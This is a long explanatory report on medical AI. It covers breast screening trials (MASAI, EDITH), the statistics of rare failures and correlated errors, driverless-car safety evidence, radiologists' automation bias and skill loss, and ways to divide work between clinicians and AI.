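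Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. In the interim results, screening found 60 in situ cancers (which have not invaded the surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without, and low-grade in situ cancers may never progress. But the final analysis found that AI increased sensitivity for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones, which is evidence that overdiagnosis does not explain all of the extra cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial's endpoints did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

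MASAI compared two processes that both included radiologists. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every examination and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, so the trial is not evidence that AI could do the reading alone. In the interim results, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7. A process that cleared those examinations automatically would have missed them.

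The result also depends on who those radiologists were. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, and 14 of them had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. All the images came from one model of machine and went through one version of one program. Lång and colleagues plan to store the mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them. That would test a new version's scores, but not how radiologists respond to them.

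### Rare failures and the rule of three

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the test then needs over 50% more cases to show the same rate.

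Only cases where the failure could have happened count towards the sample size. To show that a process misses no more than 1% of cancers, researchers need 300 women with cancer and no misses. In MASAI's double-reading group, about 6.7 women per 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or between screenings, so researchers would need to screen about 45,000 women to include 300 with cancer. If the process missed one cancer, they would need about 71,000 women. For a dangerous condition that affects one patient in 100,000, showing the same 1% limit with no misses would require 30 million patients.

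By this rule, proving through flight tests that an aircraft meets aviation's limit would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of components and add backups. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is hard to apply to imaging AI because models trained on the same scans tend to learn the same shortcuts, so their failures aren't independent.

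### Problems with matching human performance

"As good as a radiologist" is an unclear target for AI because estimates of human error vary with how error is defined. Knowable Magazine gives an average error rate of 3% to 5% for diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. In MASAI, double reading missed 26% of cancers. But so few women have cancer that its errors were only about 1.7% of all examinations, and nearly all of those errors were false alarms.

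The 26% miss rate depends on which cancers count as missed. Only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, according to retrospective studies cited by Lång and colleagues. The others were faint, invisible or not yet present. If only those with highly suspicious signs count as missed, the two radiologists missed about 7% to 10% of the cancers they could have been expected to find. A developer could therefore claim to match human performance with a miss rate of 8% or 25%, depending on the definition. The estimate is also statistically uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 78% for the sensitivity of double reading.

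Equal averages can also conceal a change in who is harmed. Suppose an old and a new process each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers.

| Women with cancer | Number | Missed by old process | Missed by new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense breasts | 300 | 60 (20%) | 120 (40%) |
| Other | 700 | 140 (20%) | 80 (11%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The total is the same, but the new process is twice as likely to miss a cancer in a woman with dense breasts. The railway rule would allow this, because it limits only the overall risk. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether it held across those groups.

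Two processes can miss the same share of cancers in every group but miss them in different women. If each process misses 200 cancers, and the old one would have caught 150 of those the new one misses, switching harms 150 women and helps 150 others. A health service might accept that exchange, but a woman whose obvious tumour the software missed could fairly object that any radiologist would have seen it.

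Replacing many readers with one model also makes errors at different hospitals correlated. Suppose 100 hospitals each see 100 cancers a year, and the number each misses typically differs from its long-run average by about 5. If the hospitals' errors are independent, one hospital's bad year is mostly offset by another's good year, and the national total varies by about √100 × 5, or 50. If all the hospitals use the same model and their errors rise and fall together, the total varies by about 100 × 5, or 500. The long-run average is the same, but a bad software update could cause hundreds of extra missed cancers before anyone noticed. A patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital might also get the same wrong answer.

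Shared errors have the one advantage that the maker can correct a fault everywhere once someone finds it, whereas retraining thousands of radiologists is slow. Using several different models across a country would limit the damage from any one of them, but each model's faults would be harder to find because it would be used on fewer patients.

### The cost of delay

A demanding standard can also lead to deaths, because patients stay with the old process while researchers collect evidence. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, describes "long, anxious waits" for scan results. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

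Waiting to adopt AI support in breast screening is not necessarily safer than adopting it early, and the harm from either depends on which effects are real. The National Health Service (NHS) does about 2.1 million breast screenings a year. If AI support finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's interim results, a year's delay would mean that about 2,100 women have their cancers found later or not at all. If AI support instead raises interval cancers by 18%, the upper limit in MASAI, a year of early adoption would cause about 670 more of them, assuming the Swedish rate of interval cancers. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some of the 2,100 cancers might never have caused harm.

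The argument for adopting AI quickly is strongest where the existing process is slow or absent, as in the Thai clinics where patients waited weeks for a specialist to grade their photographs, and weaker where two radiologists already read every mammogram. Early adoption can prevent researchers from learning whether it was the right decision, because once every hospital uses AI there is no comparison group. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

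### Simulated patients and driverless cars

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

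Gaps of 47 and 33 percentage points are too large to dismiss, and the emergency cases show that the advantage is not confined to rare diseases. But a hospital would refer many of the hard cases to specialists, so AI would not be replacing generalists working alone. A simulated patient also cannot deteriorate while waiting for a test. The percentage of correct diagnoses gives every error equal weight, although missing a heart attack does far more harm than misdiagnosing a rash. To learn whether patients would do better with the system, researchers would have to try it in real clinics and record patients' outcomes.

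Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A difference that large over that distance is strong evidence of a safety benefit, even though the company did the analysis itself.

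The evidence is weaker for deaths, which are much rarer. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a single death to show that its rate was no higher. Waymo's total mileage is only just above that, and city streets differ from the mix of roads behind the national average. The comparison is also with ordinary drivers, whereas the British standard would require the cars to match careful and competent drivers, who have fewer crashes.

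Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so these events would not appear among injury crashes. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and by the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A fault in shared software can take a whole fleet off a type of road at once, which does not happen when one human driver makes a mistake.

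### England's EDITH trial

Health services can reduce the conflict between introducing AI quickly and gathering evidence about it by giving it early to many patients, chosen at random, and using the others as a comparison group. England is doing this in the Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH) trial. Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites are due to take part over three years.

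The trial's public registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), lists a target of 660,000 women in three equal groups. In the first, two people read each mammogram, as they do now. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, as in MASAI, AI determines whether one or two people read the mammogram. Another expert or a panel reviews the case when readers disagree or, in the third group, when the AI score is very high. The process each clinic uses on a given day is chosen at random.

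EDITH applies different standards to benefit and harm. For cancer detection, the researchers will test for superiority and regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain. For recalls, they will test for non-inferiority, with a margin of two extra per 1,000 that they set in consultation with public representatives. In MASAI's interim results, the AI group had about one extra recall per 1,000.

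With about 220,000 women in each group, EDITH should measure detection well. If double reading finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women and an AI process finds 6, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 0.6 to 1.4 per 1,000, or slightly wider because the trial randomises clinic days instead of individual women. That result would show that AI support finds more cancers, but it would not prove the hypothesis as worded in the trial register, which is a gain of at least one per 1,000.

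The trial can also show whether the Swedish result holds elsewhere. The researchers have chosen four AI systems and will assign one at random to each centre. They will compare results by ethnicity, income and breast density. Towards the end, they will run the systems on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. Women whose images the AI cannot read, for example because of breast implants, stay in the analysis of the group they were assigned to, so the result will describe the process as hospitals would use it, including the cases where the AI gives no answer.

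The main analysis will come before interval cancers are known, so the first results will raise the same question as MASAI's extra cancers. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* page says researchers will follow the women for four more years. They will also count the cancers found at the next screening, three years after the first. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up then. If the number stays the same, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

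Even EDITH may not settle whether AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. If interval cancers occurred at the Swedish rate, an observed ratio of 0.88 between two of its groups would have a confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.02, which includes no difference. English women wait longer between screenings, so they have more interval cancers, which would make the confidence interval somewhat narrower. The trial also cannot show whether AI could clear mammograms alone, because at least one person will look at every image.

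## What happens when a person checks the AI

A person who checks the AI, as in MASAI and EDITH, can correct its errors but also accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Radiologists using AI did well in MASAI, but in many experiments people with AI did worse than the AI alone.

### Monitoring in aviation and process control

Engineers faced this problem in industrial plants and aircraft long before radiologists did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. She pointed out that people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who supervise automatic systems also lose skills they rarely practise, yet they have to take over when something has gone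 wrong and the task is harder than usual.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how well people notice faults that automation misses. Forty people used a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel while software watched for system faults. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They noticed the faults easily when monitoring was their only task. This lapse, called complacency, therefore seems to depend on competing demands for attention, which radiologists also face. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

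Automation bias can cause errors of commission and of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, because a radiologist can check a spot the software marked, but nothing on the screen shows where to look for a cancer it missed.

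### When checking reduces errors

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The person checking it corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share u of its correct answers. The errors that remain are those the checker failed to correct, e(1 − c), plus those the checker introduced, (1 − e)u:

team's error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)u

Checking helps only if this is lower than e. Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives:

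u < ec / (1 − e)

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the checker corrects half of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the checker corrects 25 of the AI's 50 errors. Checking then reduces the total number of errors only if the checker overturns fewer than 25 of the AI's 950 correct answers, or about 2.6%.

| AI's error rate | Checking helps if u is below (when c is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
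| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The limit gets stricter as the AI improves, because the checker has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change. A radiologist whose checks made an old model safer to use could therefore make the results of a more accurate successor worse. If people check a reliable system less carefully, c also falls, which adds to the problem.

The formula counts all errors equally. If the AI's errors were all missed cancers, the checker's errors were all false alarms, and a missed cancer counted ten times as much as a false alarm, the limit in the 5% example would rise from 2.6% to 26%. At that limit, a screening programme would recall about a quarter of healthy women, which is too many to be workable.

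### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how often radiologists follow wrong advice by asking 27 of them to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system. According to Sánchez, the first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

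| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives c, and u is 100% minus the middle column. In the 40 test cases, the advice was wrong 30% of the time. With these values, the formula gives error rates of 38%, 36% and 29%, so only the very experienced radiologists would have done better than the advice alone, and only slightly. If the advice had been wrong 5% of the time, even they would have been wrong in about 20% of cases. Many of those errors might be harmless, because careful radiologists often disagree by one BI-RADS category.

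The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled by wrong advice, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. The advice did not come from a real AI, it was wrong far more often than advice from systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers also did not compare these results with readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so radiologists may have misread some of the mammograms because they were difficult rather than because the advice was wrong.

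People may follow wrong advice from a human as readily as wrong advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way.

### False alarms on brain scans

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice from a real AI product in an experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst.

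Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The moderately experienced group went from 18 certain readings to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. The very experienced group was certain in 19 readings both times.

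The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the software. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this difference was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) similarly describes junior doctors as benefiting most from correct alerts and being most exposed to wrong ones. But emergency medicine specialists in that study also gained 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases, so a second opinion can also help experienced doctors.

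The aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers and ten false alarms, so it can't show that experts are immune. Kim and colleagues also selected scans for false alarms, not for aneurysms the software had missed, so their study is weak evidence about omission. Many of the readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook.

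### Cancers the AI does not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested errors of omission directly in *Automation bias in action*. Ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about 10) without AI but only 39% (5 to 6) with it.

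Eye tracking gave a possible explanation, which is that readers looked at slightly fewer places per second on these mammograms when they had AI (0.44 against 0.47). *AuntMinnie's Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that reading took longer when the AI displayed more marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 with four or more. Lowering the threshold to mark more cancers would therefore make reading slower.

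False alarms had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% for healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked. The marks came with suspicion scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that would otherwise have led them to recall the woman. Since readers recalled fewer women both with and without cancer in these two groups, sensitivity may have fallen partly because they were more reluctant to recall anyone, and not only because they searched less thoroughly.

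*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a larger Swedish study, found a similar pattern. It used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists went through the full process of double reading and discussion, first without AI and later with it.

| Process | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
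| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Both changes brought their results closer to the AI's own. Sensitivity was higher in the study than in the original screening, probably because the set contained many cancers, which made readers quicker to suspect one. AI could not reduce false alarms by as much in ordinary screening, where specificity was already 98%.

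Other studies have found benefits from AI, so these results do not show that it makes screening worse overall. In a study reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately and spent more time looking at real lesions. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane, 2026) describes another study, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

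The overall effect depends on how many cancers the AI misses. If it misses 15%, and readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those, total sensitivity falls by 4.8 points. Readers would have to find 5.6 points more of the other 85% to make up for it. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) in the test set of Taib and colleagues, so the set exaggerates the problem for any product that misses a smaller share.

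A wrong answer from AI can also affect treatment even when the radiologist has read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents sometimes received a misleading estimate of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. These errors would not have shown up in an experiment that recorded only the category.

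### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

People can also underuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologist's predictions had an AUC of 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

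Yet seeing the predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combined the two kinds of evidence:

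log odds after seeing AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist who used both kinds of evidence correctly would have b, the weight on the AI's prediction, and d, the weight on their own reading, equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. For example, if a radiologist thinks disease is 50% likely and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 9, the correct probability is 90%. With b at 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only 9^0.26, or about 1.8, and arrives at 64%.

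Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, it looks like further evidence of disease, and a radiologist with the weights above would raise the estimate to about 59%. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is lower than the radiologist's. If the AI is good at judging such shadows, the radiologist should lower the estimate. Radiologists made this mistake when the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, which explains why uncertain predictions did harm.

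Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these findings have no definitive test. This standard could be wrong in some cases, but the results were similar under several alternative standards. The AI was an older image classifier that showed only probabilities, so a newer system with a better display might be easier to use.

About 48% of radiologists improved with AI, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 participants from the same set of experiments. None of the following predicted who benefited: years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI, or accuracy without AI.

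When the researchers measured radiologists' skill and improvement on separate cases, they found no statistically significant relationship between the two, although many people assume that weaker radiologists benefit most from AI. When they used the same cases for both measurements, the weaker radiologists seemed to gain more. That result is misleading because a radiologist who does badly on some cases through bad luck will usually do better on them the second time, with or without AI.

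The AI's accuracy mattered more. The radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference standard on a scale from 0 to 100, but rose by 16.8 points in the rare cases when the prediction was off by more than 80 points.

These findings can be reconciled with the mammography experiment, in which inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. Readers who follow advice closely gain more when it is right but lose more when it is wrong, so their average benefit may be no different from that of other readers. A radiologist can also follow wrong advice too often and correct advice too seldom, because the two are hard to tell apart.

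### Results across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

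The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
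| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People corrected many more of the AI's errors than they introduced in the bird task, but in the hotel task they overturned slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but did not test this.

The average is only a rough guide to radiology, because results varied widely between experiments and many participants were students or online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. It also predates current models. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more combinations will fall into the group where involving a person lowered accuracy.

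Physicians using an AI can perform much worse than the AI does alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, using either ordinary reference materials or those materials and GPT-4, an early chatbot. Their median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not investigate why GPT-4 helped so little. With only six cases, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit.

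### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's warning about unpractised skills has some support in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, AI that marks adenomas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another trial of 1,058 patients.

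In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall was still linked to AI after adjustment for other measured factors.

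The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients, the season or the doctors' workload could have changed between the two periods. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the system was off. The study was also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which centres introduce AI first and then testing all the doctors without it at intervals.

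No such study seems to exist yet. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of skill loss among physicians who use AI. It is too early to claim that AI makes radiologists lose their skills.

If the Polish result is right, using AI only occasionally could be worse than not using it at all. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8.8 to 14.4 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off. Doctors would then need to use it in 29% to 41% of colonoscopies to break even. This is only a rough guide because it combines results from different doctors and patients. A hospital that always has AI available would be affected mainly when the AI broke down or when a doctor had to judge whether it was working.

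### Explanations and stated confidence

Developers often try to prevent over-reliance by showing how the AI reached its answer, for example with a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 92 radiologists in 2,760 assessments of individual breasts. About 27% of the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some also saw a heat map, and others saw a heat map and a list of features such as the lesion's shape and edge. The explanations did little to stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions.

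In a second experiment, radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The videos also made little difference. A senior radiologist, not a model, drew the heat maps, so the study does not rule out that a better kind of explanation could work. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference across their 106 experiments.

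There are reasons to expect this. Many explanations are approximations calculated after the AI gives its answer, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer, as Sánchez notes. A heat map may also make a wrong answer more convincing by drawing attention to an area that looks slightly unusual. And if the AI has missed a cancer, the heat map will not show where it is.

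Another common proposal is to show the AI's confidence. Dratsch has recommended displaying a probability with each result, according to RSNA. However, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw probabilities and still used them badly, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from stated confidence. Results were better in the study presented at the 2026 RSNA conference, perhaps because telling radiologists to rely on their own judgement for uncertain mammograms means they do not have to combine two probabilities, which is difficult.

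### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane, a breast radiologist, advises residents to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. This should help most with omission, because the radiologist has already searched the whole image before learning that the AI found nothing. Studies of older computer-aided detection, cited by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, provide some support. A poor system significantly harmed radiologists' performance when they saw its marks from the start, and the risk was lower when they read the images themselves first.

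In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten residents who read mammograms without AI, then read them again four weeks later with their original answers and the AI's output. The residents changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. The share of suspicious breasts they identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, while the share of unsuspicious breasts they cleared changed little. The reference standard was two experts' opinions, not biopsies. The study also had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the second look.

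A person who forms an opinion first can still be misled by the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays of arms and hands before seeing a heat map and then the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at abnormal X-rays.

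Reading the images before seeing the AI's output also gives up some of the time that AI saves. In the aneurysm study, radiologists looked at the AI's marks before the original images, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. In the Swedish study, AI cut the time for double reading from 21 to 13 seconds. A hospital that bought AI to reduce workload may not want to lose these savings. A radiologist under time pressure may also open the AI's output early unless the software prevents it.

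### Training and planted errors

General training about AI does not seem to be enough to keep its errors from misleading physicians. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of wrong advice, only that it did not eliminate it.

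Letting people experience the system's failures may work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who used an automated decision aid in a simulated process-control task. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. This was a small laboratory experiment, but its result is consistent with the 1993 flight simulator study, in which people monitored software more carefully when its reliability varied.

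Hospitals could also plant AI errors in radiologists' routine work. Airport security systems already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener that the weapon wasn't real. A hospital could occasionally add an old scan with a known cancer that the AI had missed, and tell the radiologist the answer afterwards. This would remind radiologists that the AI makes mistakes and measure c, the share of AI errors they correct.

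Without planted cases, c is very hard to measure in screening. If 6.7 women per 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses 15% of those cancers, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees only about five cancers that the AI missed. Planting 40 cases would give an estimate of c with a standard error of about 8 percentage points if c is 50%. The software would have to keep these cases out of real patients' records, and radiologists would spend time on scans that help no current patient. Planting many cancers could also make radiologists recall more healthy women, since the Swedish readers had much lower specificity when half of the women had cancer.

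Planted errors could make under-reliance worse by teaching radiologists to distrust correct advice. To monitor this, a hospital needs to know u, the share of the AI's correct answers that radiologists overturn. Pesapane suggests recording every disagreement with the AI. Once the diagnoses are known, this log would show how often the radiologists and the AI were each right, and would let radiologists see whether they regularly overrule correct advice. Agarwal and colleagues mention evidence that radiologists who judge their own accuracy more realistically gain more from AI, so this kind of feedback is worth testing.

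## Ways to divide work between clinician and AI

In most experiments on how people check AI advice, a radiologist read every scan and received the AI's advice. Hospitals can also have the AI check the radiologist's readings, sort the scans, draft the reports or clear some scans without a radiologist. The errors that reach patients differ between these arrangements.

| Role of the AI | Order of work | Errors that get through |
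|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Radiologist reads with the AI's marks on the screen | Disease the AI does not mark and the radiologist overlooks; wrong marks the radiologist accepts |
| Second reader | Radiologist reads first, AI checks, a person settles disagreements | Disease both miss; correct alerts the person dismisses |
| Queue triage | AI sorts the scans, radiologist reads all of them | Delays for ill patients whose scans the AI ranks low |
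| Author of a draft | AI writes the report, radiologist edits and signs it | Findings missing from the draft; invented findings left in |
| Autonomous reader | AI clears normal scans, radiologist reads the rest | Disease in any scan the AI clears |

### AI as second reader

An AI that checks a scan after the radiologist has written the report cannot influence the first reading. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its findings with the reports on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. It flagged 5,289 disagreements, and an outside radiologist who reviewed them all confirmed 47 clinically relevant findings missing from the reports.

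The review took less than five hours, or under seven minutes for each missed finding it identified. But the reviewer dismissed about 112 alerts for every useful one, spending an average of three seconds on each, and may have dismissed some real findings. The study also could not count disease that both the radiologist and the software had missed.

In breast screening, AI can replace one of the two human readers, as it does in one group of the EDITH trial. The Berlin company Vara received European certification for this use in October 2025, according to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?* If a radiologist and an AI each missed 20% of cancers independently, only 4% would be missed by both. The real figure is probably higher, because faint cancers are hard for both to detect. A cancer that only the AI flags also goes undiagnosed if the people who settle the disagreement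 side with the radiologist.

### AI as triage

When AI only reorders the queue of scans to be read, its benefit depends on what happens after the report. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

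AI prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days.

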